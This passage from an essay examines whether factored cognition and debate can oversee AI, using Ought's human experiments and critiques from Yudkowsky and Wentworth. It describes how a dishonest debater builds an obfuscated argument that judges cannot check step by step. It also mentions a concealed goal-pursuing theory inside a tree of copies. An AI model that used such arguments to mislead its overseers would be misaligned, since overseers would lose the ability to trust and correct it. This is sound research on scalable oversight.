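H could reject the heap argument because its conclusion was obviously false, and send the population argument to a single copy because it was short. Neither approach works against what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument. In debates about physics problems, they found that a dishonest debater could often defend a wrong answer with a long argument that contained a fatal error. Both debaters knew the answer was wrong, but neither knew where the error was. The honest debater could only tell the judge that each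 step had a small chance of being false.

Their logical example shows how to build one:

1. Take a false claim, F, and find another claim, A, that is as likely to be true as false.
2. Argue that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true. Exactly one of these must be false.
3. Defend each of them in the same way, using new claims that are also as likely to be true as false. Now there are four steps, and exactly one is false.
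4. Keep going. Each round doubles the number of steps and leaves a single false one.

After 13 rounds the argument has 8,192 steps, each with a probability of about 0.9999. The numbers are nearly the same as in the sorites, but here the judge can't see that the conclusion is false. A copy who checks one step will almost certainly pass it, and will be right to do so.

H can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can look similar. Barnes and Christiano drew two partial trees of honest arguments about physics problems. Each had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete, and a judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a claim to favor the honest side. An expert may know the answer for a fairly short reason, but need a far longer argument to convince someone who lacks the expert's concepts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the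 same difficulty for AI, where a computation may be quite short in a form that another AI can judge, but far too long to write out in steps that a person can judge.

Barnes and Christiano thought this might seriously limit amplification as well as debate. When a reader of their post asked how it would affect amplification, the short answer was that H might split a question into subquestions the model can't answer, and that nobody can always tell a bad tree from a good one without unpacking all of it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust only arguments small enough for a search to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

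Adams's work helps show how much robustness matters. Suppose an argument uses four claims, each 80 per cent likely. If it needs all four, the uncertainty of the conclusion can reach 80 per cent. If any one of them is enough, it can't exceed 20 per cent. Huemer says that four lines of argument lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, and if they are independent, a hidden flaw in one wouldn't ruin the case. H could give more weight to arguments like this. The tree would have to check each line separately, but no copy would need extra context.

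Another commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that the honest debater's reasons for thinking so might be hard to explain. Someone who has solved many physics problems may simply feel that one approach will get messy, and a judge can't check that feeling.

Philosophers can end up in this position without a dishonest opponent. Zeno argued that nothing moves, and people can know he was wrong without being able to say which step fails. Huemer accepts that rejecting an argument this way is sometimes rational, but thinks most philosophers are wrong to treat the Repugnant Conclusion as such a case. In the physics debates, both debaters at least knew which answer was wrong. If a copy reads a long argument about personal identity and insists there is a mistake somewhere, H can't tell by checking single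 steps whether the copy has noticed a real flaw or just dislikes the conclusion.

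## Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought set out to learn how often a tree of copies would go wrong, which only an experiment with real people can show. Examples on paper show only how it could. Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, had started with a broader interest in tools for thinking. In *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace* (2017), he considered how machine-learning systems might help people with vague problems by talking to them in ordinary language. By 2018 Ought had a narrower focus, which was to study when factored cognition works. Christiano sat on Ought's board, so the people running these tests hoped that the method would work.

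One early project was directly about considered judgment. Volunteers estimated the probability that a political statement or a rough numerical estimate was true, then estimated it again after more time to think. Ought and its collaborators wanted to predict the slow judgments mostly from the quick ones, which is close to what a model imitating H's reflection would have to do. But the data were poorly suited to this. Two of the researchers tried making the predictions themselves, found it very hard, and did about as well as a simple model. According to Ought's July *Progress update* (2018), the project took about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time alone and yielded relatively little scientifically.

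### Software for question trees

Ought also built two tools for splitting up questions. Mosaic, by Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber, was a web app for creating and editing trees of questions and answers. Patchwork, by Ben Weinstein-Raun, was a command-line program meant as a better foundation for adding more users and automation.

In both, a person works in a "workspace" that contains a question, the subquestions asked so far and their answers. In an example from Ought, the question is "What is 351 × 5,019?" The worker asks one helper for 300 × 5,019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks another for 50 × 5,019 and gets 250,950. A third helper adds those two numbers and one more 5,019, and the worker replies with the total, 1,761,669. None of the helpers needs to know the original question.

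Derek Elkins then wrote a successor to Patchwork called Affable, which records what people do and repeats it in similar cases. After Elkins worked through two small examples in the lambda calculus, a minimal language that can express any computation, Affable could evaluate every later expression without help. So a tree of people can run any program, and if it can't solve a problem, that's because the people have failed to come up with the right program in short pieces. Nobody has a program for solving philosophical problems, so a tree that worked on philosophy would have to come up with one.

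By July 2018 people had only used Mosaic informally, one at a time. Ought regretted not trying it with several people, because that would have been an easy way to learn how much harder it is to split a question when the workers are isolated from each other. Someone who writes a whole tree alone already knows what every subquestion is for, so the subquestions may look more self-contained than they are. The same caution applies to trees that researchers write as illustrations, such as the one for the two transit systems.

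### Reading questions in ninety seconds

Late in 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace. According to Ought's December *Progress update* (2018), questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours. The groups therefore solved only a few of the questions they tried, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all with more time.

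The rush itself seemed to make the work harder. Ought became more optimistic about limiting how much people could read and write, for example to 400 characters of each. That would be a tight limit for philosophy. Huemer's three premises for the Repugnant Conclusion take about 400 characters, and the reader also needs the welfare figures for each world. Someone with that limit could judge a premise but would struggle to weigh the whole argument.

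Ought also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited time. They answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether splitting up a problem works, so the other participants could work on the more informative ones. This makes sense when people can tell which subquestions are routine. In philosophy, people often disagree about that, and nobody has the answers an oracle would need.

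Ought was hesitant to draw conclusions, but described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It thought that with more practice and time, its participants could probably learn to solve SAT questions reliably, and that the sessions probably hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem.

### The relay

In Ought's other experiment of 2018, programmers took turns on one problem instead of working in a tree. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on amplification, had suggested the game. Ben Goldhaber built software for it, called Relay, and ran the experiment from September to November. Ought wanted to see what strategies people would invent if nobody made them ask subquestions.

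The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and a working program. Ought expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes for each. The first player got the problem, a shared document for notes, and a code editor. After ten minutes a new player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

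A simple Project Euler problem asks for the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. It shows how well this could go. Let p(n, k) be the number of ways to write n using only numbers up to k. Either a sum doesn't contain k, or removing one k leaves a sum for n − k, so

p(n, k) = p(n, k − 1) + p(n − k, k).

A player who finds this rule can hand it over in one line, along with the simplest cases. The next player can turn it into code without knowing why it is true, and the program returns 190,569,291.

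In the actual experiment, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, and 25 of those had chains of more than five people. In 48 hours of work altogether, they solved four. Some of the attempts went like this:

| Problem | Turns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | Significant progress, but not solved |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | Wrong by 0.00000001 |
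| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | Not solved |

The last problem is about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. One line of the code wrongly recorded the first digit as not yet used. The mistake remained until the end of the chain of nearly seven hours of work because players had trouble finding it in ten minutes.

On average, each problem received 72 minutes of work, which would have been enough for one person to solve many of them. This comparison is rough because the players spread their time unevenly and Ought didn't have them solve the same problems alone, which some probably couldn't have done anyway. Ought concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person at this kind of problem.

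### What the next player needs

One player later said that on some problems, it was easy to understand the work so far and continue. On others, the player opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took the whole ten minutes.

The player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. But finding a bug often meant understanding both the problem and the code.

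If each player adds half a page of notes and reads a page a minute, the twenty-first player inherits ten pages and spends the whole ten-minute turn reading them. The first twenty players will have spent 95 of their 200 minutes reading, and adding more players won't help unless somebody shortens the notes.

Some players labelled their contributions, crossed out dead ends and spent whole turns tidying up. Ought reported that it also helped to write tests for parts of the problem and to keep a list of tasks with the good next steps marked. But people usually needed several turns to learn to make a small contribution and leave things in better order for the next player, and many only took a few. They also worked mostly with strangers and couldn't be confident that the earlier code was correct.

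Goldhaber later said that there wasn't much to conclude about the larger question. The groups had found the problems hard, but the cause might have been the problems themselves, the mix of people or the software. John Wentworth, a critic of splitting up problems, has since treated the result as stronger evidence. Another commentator pointed out that Ought tended to choose tasks where success would support the method, rather than tasks where failure would rule it out. A few dozen people might fail at something that a much larger or partly automated tree could do.

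### Handing over a philosophical problem

None of the questions Ought is known to have tried in 2018 was philosophical. Ought's *A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving* proposed five tests, including two open-ended questions about which Airbnb to stay at and what to work on next. Both depend on what one person wants, and the system could ask that person. In its survey of methods, Ought also mentioned investing $100,000 "to achieve the most social good". This would soon lead to questions about population ethics, but Ought offered it only as an example of a cognitive task.

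The nearest thing to metaphilosophy was a tree in which people first ask what approach to take to a problem and then apply the answer. In a May 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller called this kind of reasoning in some ways the most important, but he later told a reader that the tree contained little more than a screenshot showed. He also admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in the talk's examples. The examples split up fairly concrete problems, but a system meant to go far beyond its overseer would need general methods for learning and reasoning with concepts, which seemed harder to get right.

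The same talk covered the kind of problem that philosophy is most likely to pose. Someone halfway through a mathematics textbook can solve an exercise because they have solved dozens of simpler ones and developed a feel for the subject. Ought recognised that a group of people with fifteen minutes each would have to replace that feel with something explicit, but Stuhlmüller wasn't sure how. He suggested first translating the relevant parts of the book into precise statements that people could ask questions about. He acknowledged that this resembled early attempts at rule-based AI, which failed, but he hoped to do better because his scheme could use enormous computations that a trained model would later approximate.

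Some philosophical work resembles the primality test. A player can look for a counterexample like Gettier's without reading anything earlier players wrote, so a relay of philosophers might do this well.

Other work is more like finding the bug. Suppose the second player in a relay on free will uses "could have done otherwise" to mean that nothing prevented the person from choosing differently, while the ninth uses it to mean that the person might have chosen differently even if everything beforehand had been the same. Each paragraph may be fine, and the mistake appears only when someone compares them. A glossary at the top of the notes would help, but someone must first notice that the phrase needs an entry.

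A way of seeing the problem, which is part of what Dai called the hidden state, is even harder to hand over. After long thought, a player might conclude that the dispute about free will is mainly about when blame is fair, and that physics matters much less than people assume. The next player may spend the whole turn arguing against this or accept it too readily. In a study of how people pass on strategies for using a tool, researchers found that passing on a causal theory could make the next person do worse. They suspected the theory had led recipients to stop experimenting too soon.

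The programmers also had a website that rejected wrong answers, even one that was off by a hundred-millionth. If 41 people worked in turn on a philosophical question and one in the middle made a mistake, they would still reach a conclusion, and nobody would know about the mistake.

In other ways the relay was harder than HCH would be. Copies of H would know one another's habits and be equally skilled. If each had an eight-hour day, reading ten pages would take about two per cent of it. Shlegeris had guessed that the game would be impossible with ten-second turns and much easier with two-week turns. The turn length that philosophy needs depends on how much of a philosopher's understanding can be put into notes.

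The player who described the ten-page documents also said that the relay felt much like returning to one's own project after a break. This suggests an experiment better suited to philosophy than another round of puzzles. One philosopher could work on a problem in short sessions over several weeks, relying on notes, while a relay of different philosophers worked on the same problem for the same total time. Other philosophers could then compare the results without knowing which was which. If the returning philosopher regularly did better than equally skilled people in the relay, the likely reason would be something the returning philosopher remembered but hadn't written down.

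## Judging arguments one step at a time

In Ought's 2018 experiments, groups had to come up with the answers themselves. In March 2019, Ought began asking people to judge answers that experts had already written. Oracles could keep large trees of questions manageable by answering for whole branches, but someone then had to choose which branches to expand. One option was to let an adversary choose, and the adversary would win by finding a place where splitting up the question failed. Ought noted that this was already close to having people evaluate an expert's answers.

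The new experiments were also much bigger. Ought (2018) reported about 100 participant-hours of experiments for that whole year. By October 2019, more than 60 people were contributing a total of over 150 hours a week.

### A judge who can read 650 characters

Most of that time went into a game about album reviews from the music website Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what the reviewer thought of the album, but could read only 650 characters of the review (roughly a hundred words). Two experts had read the whole review, and each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other was trying to trick the judge into accepting a wrong answer. Neither could lie about what the review said or where a quotation came from.

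The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. Each question started a new round, in which the experts again gave two answers and a different judge, with the same reading limit, had to choose between them. This continued until a judge chose without asking another question.

By October, Ought hadn't shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. It had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but most of the players' strategies depended on the particular rules or the kind of text. In one of the more general strategies, from Christiano and William Saunders, the judge always begins by asking the experts how to decide between the two answers, and then follows that procedure. A tree would need to include similar questions about method to do philosophy. But the malicious expert also proposes a procedure, so another judge has to choose between the two.

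The trees were still too large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced an answer. Ought then had the experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest. This saves a lot of work if the honest expert knows where the other answer is wrong, but it wouldn't help with a long argument whose flaw nobody can find. Ought decided to design its own strategies and test them in small parts.

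### Forty-nine film reviews

The experiment that Ought published in January 2020 used claims and short arguments instead of questions and open-ended trees. An expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that the expert thought was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then argued for it with a few subclaims, each supported by quotations. Another expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

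One of the arguments, slightly simplified, went like this:

- The reviewer is glad that the film's political message reached the world although China banned the film.
  - The reviewer stresses the film's political reading of Chinese history.
  - The reviewer stresses its criticism of Chinese Communism.
  - The reviewer describes how politically charged its reception was.
  - The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading in spite of the ban.

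This argument has five steps. In four of them, the judge checks one subclaim against its quotations. In the fifth, the judge sees the main claim and the subclaims and estimates how likely the main claim is if all the subclaims are true. At least four people judged each step, and none of them saw the review. Ought tried to keep people from judging two steps of the same argument. The pool of judges was sometimes too small for this, so Ought excluded the judgments of anyone who reported already knowing too much.

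Ought accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely. It called this a "weakest-link" rule.

The claim about the Chinese film was false. The reviewer was glad that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history, and the subclaims contain no evidence that the political message was also a reason. The judges missed this gap. The expert who wrote the rebuttals couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation stated the problem.

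Ought collected 2,722 judgments. People who saw only a claim, without an argument, couldn't tell whether it was true. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to guess, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. To score the other judgments, Ought had to decide how pessimistically to summarise the estimates for each step and how high that summary had to be for the step to pass. The table shows the results with the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of the accepted claims true.

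| What the judges worked from | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The full argument, one step each | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges did better on the last row than someone who rejected every claim, who would have been right 51 per cent of the time. They also caught some bad arguments in the way Ought had hoped, by noticing an implausible step. Ought took the 25th percentile of the estimates for each step, a fairly pessimistic summary, and looked for steps where it fell below 25 per cent. Nine of the arguments for false claims had such a step, but only one of the arguments for true claims did.

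This is weak evidence for factored cognition, though. Ought chose the settings after seeing the results, and other settings did much worse. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75 per cent, the overall score was only 55 per cent. More importantly, Ought couldn't show that full arguments worked better than a claim with a few quotations, which a judge can assess in one step. The people judging full arguments even had slightly more to read at the top step. The claims also suited the experiment, because Ought's staff wrote them with two-level arguments in mind and they didn't go far beyond what the reviews said.

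The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, even in arguments this short. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was above 50 per cent for most steps, including steps supporting claims that the experts considered false. They accepted some of the true claims almost unanimously, but did not reject any false claim with similar agreement.

### How judging errors add up

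Suppose all five steps of an argument are sound, but a judge wrongly rejects a sound step 15 per cent of the time. If a different judge checks each step, the chance that the whole argument passes is

0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44.

More than half of sound five-step arguments would therefore fail, and a sound twenty-step argument would pass only about 4 per cent of the time. These failures come entirely from the judges' errors, unlike in the argument about the heap, where each premise was slightly doubtful.

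The same errors make the judges look better at catching bad arguments than they are. Suppose one of the five steps is unsound and a judge has an 85 per cent chance of rejecting it. The argument is then rejected 92 per cent of the time, partly because judges sometimes reject one of the four sound steps by mistake. H might then spend a day trying to repair a sound step.

If the mistakes are independent, as when someone misreads a word or stops paying attention, asking several people and taking the majority's answer works very well:

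| Judges per step | Chance of rejecting a sound step | Chance that five sound steps all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 73% |
| 5 | 3% | 87% |
| 7 | 1% | 94% |

Ought collected an average of seven or eight judgments per step. If its judges' only errors had been independent slips at this rate, majority voting would have kept nearly all the sound arguments from being rejected.

Voting doesn't help when most people share a mistaken idea of what counts as support. For example, a reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. Some judges would accept a few lines from those paragraphs as evidence that the film is avant-garde, while others would want the reviewer to say so outright. Suppose 60 per cent of people take the stricter view and it is wrong. A single judge then accepts the evidence 40 per cent of the time, a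 panel of seven deciding by majority vote accepts it 29 per cent of the time, and a panel of 101 accepts it about 2 per cent of the time. Larger panels do worse here because they reflect the majority view more reliably.

The judges in Ought's experiment seem to have shared many of their errors. To find out why individual arguments went wrong, Ought used a setting that accepted a step only if about three-quarters of its judges thought the claim more likely true than false. Nine false claims still passed, so a large majority of judges had accepted each step in the arguments for them. In eight of the nine arguments, the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing.

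Sometimes the judges did nothing wrong. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. Write S for the claim, q for a quotation and t for the full review. Ought described cases like this as ones where

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who saw only q was right to find S fairly likely. The clues that the activists were older, such as a mention that one was a college graduate, were scattered through the review, and rebuttals were limited to 200 characters. Adding more judges who saw the same quotations would not have changed the outcome.

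The setting that produced the best results used roughly the lowest estimate anyone gave for a step instead of a majority vote, and rejected the step if that estimate was below 23 per cent. One very sceptical judge could therefore make an argument fail, and adding judges makes sound arguments more likely to fail. Each argument received about 32 judgments. If such low estimates were independent, giving them to sound steps only about 3 per cent of the time would be enough to make 14 of the 24 true claims fail. Noise was probably not the only cause, since Ought also found badly built arguments for some of its true claims.

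One way to reduce shared errors is to choose judges who differ from each other. Stuhlmüller listed voting among models trained on different datasets as a way to make language models more accurate. In HCH, by contrast, every judge is a copy of H. The copies would probably disagree less than Ought's participants did, but that wouldn't be evidence that they were right.

### Steps with no text behind them

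In the film experiment, Ought could count mistakes as well as disagreements, because anyone who doubted a verdict could check the review and because Ought used only claims that an expert felt sure about. Nobody could do the calculation above for a philosophical argument, because it requires knowing how often judges wrongly reject sound steps. Suppose three judges out of ten reject the step from "nobody chooses their own character" to "nobody deserves blame for what they do". A majority vote would overrule them whether they were careless or had noticed something that the other seven missed.

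The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists properties that make it easier to train AI on a task. Two are that everyone agrees what a good solution is, and that the result of checking a solution correlates closely with its quality. The film-review task had the first property, at least for clear claims, but was weak on the second, and philosophical questions usually lack both.

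The judges' most common mistake, overlooking missing evidence, is also easy to make in philosophy. For instance, someone might argue that it is wrong to buy meat from factory farms, using these subclaims:

- Factory farming makes animals suffer.
- Causing suffering without a good reason is wrong.
- Most people can eat well without meat.

A judge who assumes that all three are true may well accept the conclusion. But none of them connects one person's shopping with the suffering of any animal, and some philosophers doubt that a single purchase makes a difference. This doubt may have a good answer, but the argument doesn't contain one. As with the Chinese film, someone who checked each subclaim perfectly would still miss the gap.

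Ought proposed several remedies but hadn't yet tried any of them. One was to let rebuttals make claims of their own, with supporting evidence. This would be essential in philosophy, where there is usually nothing to quote. An expert could then write that the argument about meat doesn't show that one purchase matters. However, a judge would have to assess that claim too, along with any reply to it. The exchange has to stop at the reviewer's words when the argument is about a film review, but in philosophy it stops when people run out of objections or time, or reach a judgment they find obvious.

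Ought also wanted larger trees, with simpler steps and room for indirect evidence. It hoped that trees five levels deep would eventually let people judge claims about whole collections of books. But larger trees give judging errors more chances to add up. If an argument grows from five steps to twenty, the chance of wrongly rejecting each step must fall from 15 per cent to about 4 per cent to keep the argument's chance of passing at 44 per cent. That might be realistic for film reviews, where smaller steps are often easier to judge. In an argument about blame, splitting a step may just move the disagreement to a subclaim about what people deserve.

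Other remedies were clearer guidelines, more practice for the judges and better checks on the claims. Ought also considered starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Guidelines would probably reduce the disagreement about what counts as support. For a film review, Ought could write a rule about irony and see whether it made the verdicts more accurate. But to write a rule about when an intuition counts as evidence for a moral theory, Ought would have to take a side in a philosophical dispute, and the judges would then agree more often because Ought had settled part of the question for them.

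Some philosophical claims are about a text. For example, a researcher could ask whether a chapter of Hume's *Treatise* denies that people have a self, have specialists build arguments for true and false readings, and give each step of an argument to a different judge. This small change to Ought's design would test whether judges can follow philosophical prose in short extracts, but not whether they can work out if Hume was right.

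### The end of the experiments with people

Owain Evans, one of the researchers, announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). In the only comment on the post, Wei Dai later asked whether this was the last update. The results didn't seem very conclusive to Dai, who had seen no sign of the further experiments Ought had talked about and asked what this implied for proposals that depend on factored cognition.

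It was the last update on experiments of this kind. Ought later said it had finished the evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before the results came out. It moved on to Elicit, a tool that first helped forecasters and later helped researchers find and summarise papers. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

Ought began moving to language models while people were still playing the album-review game. In 2019 it built a system with GPT-2, an early language model. The system split up questions such as where a river with a given source ends, looked up the parts on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30 per cent of a standard set of such questions correctly. In Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research* (2024), Elicit's founders described the human experiments as a simulation of future work with AI. A participant who had read the whole text stood in for an AI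 system that can read far more than its supervisor. Stuhlmüller said that Ought could have run the same experiments with language models if suitable ones had existed in 2017.

Ought gave its fullest answer to Dai's larger question in its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022. Ought said that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing how to split it up. When an experiment failed, Ought often couldn't tell whether a simpler task would have worked or whether the method was at fault. The findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". The film-review results therefore neither refute factored cognition nor give it much support.

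Elicit gave Ought tasks that people wanted done. Ought's example in the same session was finding out whether a medical study was double-blind. The system can break this into smaller questions, first whether the participants knew which treatment they were getting, then whether there was a placebo, then whether a particular paragraph mentions one. As with a film review, the answer is usually somewhere in the text.

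Stuhlmüller later raised a similar question about discouraging results from experiments on debate. He wondered how much they were due to judges seeing so little, and how much to details of how people could interact with the models. We can't tell from Ought's own experiments, because they never compared judges who saw one step with judges who saw the whole argument.

The founders still believe in checking how a system reached an answer, but they have moved away from having people go through every step. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning* (2026), Jungwon Byun, who co-founded Elicit, said that doing so is inefficient and doesn't really scale. She preferred to test whether the conclusions are consistent and how much they change when the inputs do. Stuhlmüller considered it an open question how much to check the process and how much the result. He was fairly optimistic about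 checking many important properties of a fuzzy task, but thought it "a much rougher prospect" to reduce something like company strategy entirely to parts that people can verify.

Elicit's choice of customers fits this view. *What's going on in AI?* (2026) describes how the company makes hard-to-verify tasks easier to verify, partly by splitting them up, and names health economics as the best field for this so far. Estimates of whether a drug is worth its price are hard to check, but they draw on data from clinical trials and insurance claims. Elicit acknowledges that the hardest decisions about government and AI have no such data to draw on.

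The consistency checks could be useful in philosophy because they don't require knowing the right answer. One of Stuhlmüller's examples is breaking a problem down in different ways to see whether the conclusion stays the same. H could have one group of copies approach free will through the conditions for fair blame and another through the physics of choice. If the groups reached opposite conclusions, H would know that at least one had gone wrong. If they agreed, both could still have started from the same mistaken assumption.

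## Whether a large organisation can understand what no member does

Ought's groups might have done better with more practice and better tasks, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth gave reasons to expect trouble even then. Yudkowsky argued in 2018 that a group whose members each work for only a day will either fail at hard problems or solve them in a way that its members' good intentions don't control. Wentworth argued in 2022 that companies split up difficult thinking all the time, and mostly do it badly.

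### An invention that takes longer than a day

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky imagines copies of a smart person who has learned only arithmetic. Each copy runs for one day, long enough to learn to use algebra. He asks how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

Training a network means adjusting its parameters, which may be millions of numbers, so that it makes fewer errors. Write θ for the parameters and g(θ) for the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error changes as each parameter changes. The slope shows which way is downhill but not how far to go, because the slope itself changes along the way. The Hessian, C, is a table of how every slope changes with every parameter. For a million parameters it has a trillion entries, too many to be practical. Hessian-free optimization never writes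 the table down. It only needs the table's effect on one direction v at a time, and subtracting two slopes gives a good estimate of that:

Cv ≈ (g(θ + εv) − g(θ)) / ε,

where ε is a small number. The method uses a series of such estimates to choose each step.

A copy who knows only arithmetic could do this subtraction if somebody supplied the numbers, but would be very unlikely to think of the method. Yudkowsky chose the example because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. People can understand a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but he knew of no comparison that would explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for someone without calculus to design anything with it. (He admitted that the example was slightly dated, since nobody used the method any more.)

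So either someone in the group comes to understand the method, which takes more than a day, or the group carries out a procedure that none of its members understands. Yudkowsky compared each member in the second case to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

He also compared the group to the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. An English speaker sits in a room with a huge set of instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person uses the instructions to pass back fluent answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Many critics answer that the room as a whole understands Chinese, even though the person doesn't.

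Yudkowsky accepted that answer and pointed out that it means a meal the room orders in Chinese won't reflect what the person inside likes to eat. In the same way, kind people can carry out the steps of a procedure that does harm. Letting them break the rules when they see fit wouldn't help, because people who don't understand an optimization method can't tell whether the group is using it for good or evil.

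This was close to what Christiano had in mind. He had described people who live for a single day and pass messages to one another, none of them aware of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and thought Christiano found the name amusing but perhaps fair.

### Christiano's replies

Yudkowsky also argued that more thinking may stop helping. Suppose a Go program's moves get somewhat better the longer it runs, up to a limit. Engineers could train a second program to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, continue from there, and repeat the process. This would save time, but the moves would never get better than the original program's limit, because the system has no outside score for judging which moves are good.

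Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he expected that people, even those with very little time, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face. Yudkowsky was more comfortable with this if the people were long-lived. He thought a civilization of Paul Christianos could do nice things, but the need for training examples limited each person to a day. If the members had an IQ of 90 and one day each, he wasn't sure they would ever invent fire or the wheel.

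In the comments, Christiano gave a more specific answer than "eventually converge" to the question of how the group gets past calculus. He said that people can distribute anything they can formalize. Suppose a theory is defined as whatever satisfies two constraints, A and B. One copy can keep track of A and another of B, while a third works with "the theory that satisfies both" and asks about the details when it needs them. On this view, intuition mostly lets an expert reach quickly what formal steps would reach slowly. The tree can be slow because a trained model will later imitate its answers.

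Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes a similar case, in which copies who don't know calculus have to build a rocket. Their knowledge builds up in a shared memory, and they act as workers in a larger system, "much like ants in an ant colony". Zhu thought strong HCH could probably do this but was still somewhat confused about the details.

But ants don't understand the colony, so this reply accepts Yudkowsky's second possibility. It explains how the group could be capable but leaves open how the members' values would govern the result. Christiano recognised that if copies only manipulate symbols, they may not notice that a theory they are using to make predictions is also pursuing a goal of its own. He hoped that a theory can't work against the group without containing some reasoning about how to do so, and that other copies could split up the job of finding and understanding that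 reasoning. Zhu's FAQ still lists as an open problem whether people can safely split up every task they care about without becoming "human transistors" in a machine that nobody has checked.

A discussion in the comments suggests that the length of each turn matters more than the number of people. One reader found it plausible that 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, could match one scientist working for a year. The same reader doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each, about 190 years in total, could match one scientist with a week, unless they acted as transistors. In a week, a scientist might be able to spend a day or two learning what everyone else has found and then add to it. Nobody can take in the whole problem in ten minutes, so the understanding has to be spread across people who each have a fragment.

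Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether people can decompose thinking, and he suggested testing this by finding simple tasks on which they would predict different results. He saw a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break up even a task like designing Hessian-free optimization, in a way that didn't look like people acting as transistors. He expected good demonstrations within one or two years.

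Two years later a reader asked about the experiments, which hadn't appeared. Christiano said that there had been reasonable progress on easier questions, including some physics problems, but much less than he had hoped. He had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and how hard it is to get things done. That is a fair reading, since only a few people had been working on it, but his main reply to Yudkowsky still depends on experiments that nobody has completed.

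Another commenter thought ordinary companies were a reason for optimism. A company can do things that no employee could do alone, and it doesn't seem to be running a procedure that nobody understands. Companies do behave badly, but usually only moderately, perhaps because the executives have a fairly good idea of what the company as a whole is doing. If so, a tree of copies would be safer when those near the top can follow the plan, even if they don't know the details.

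### The evidence from ordinary companies

Wentworth thinks that companies are some of the best evidence against the method. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and finds it strange that anyone would expect one to work well. (He warned that he was stating his intuitions in an uncharitable form, and that his considered opinions were usually kinder.)

He accepts that people can split up some problems. Assembly lines do it, and so do competitive markets, where many firms make interchangeable products and a buyer doesn't need to know how any of them works. He is much more optimistic about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But if a large project relies mainly on factoring, people have to split the subproblems too, and then their subproblems, and a single one that they can't split may spoil the result. If people can split 99 out of 100 subproblems, and the exceptions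 are scattered at random, a project with 200 subproblems has only about a 13 per cent chance of containing no exceptions.

Most of Wentworth's evidence comes from working life. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve but knows little law, while a lawyer knows the law but not what the business needs. Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to end up with a much better contract than the two would together. He had seen the same problem between product designers and engineers, and between home buyers and mortgage salesmen. He argues that people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries and still have no general solution. These examples make it plausible that something is lost when two people each have half the knowledge a task requires. They don't show how much is lost, and business owners still find it worth hiring lawyers.

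Wentworth also cited Ought's relay. A participant had told him that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the shared notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought anyone familiar with real companies would have predicted this, but Ought itself drew much weaker conclusions from the relay.

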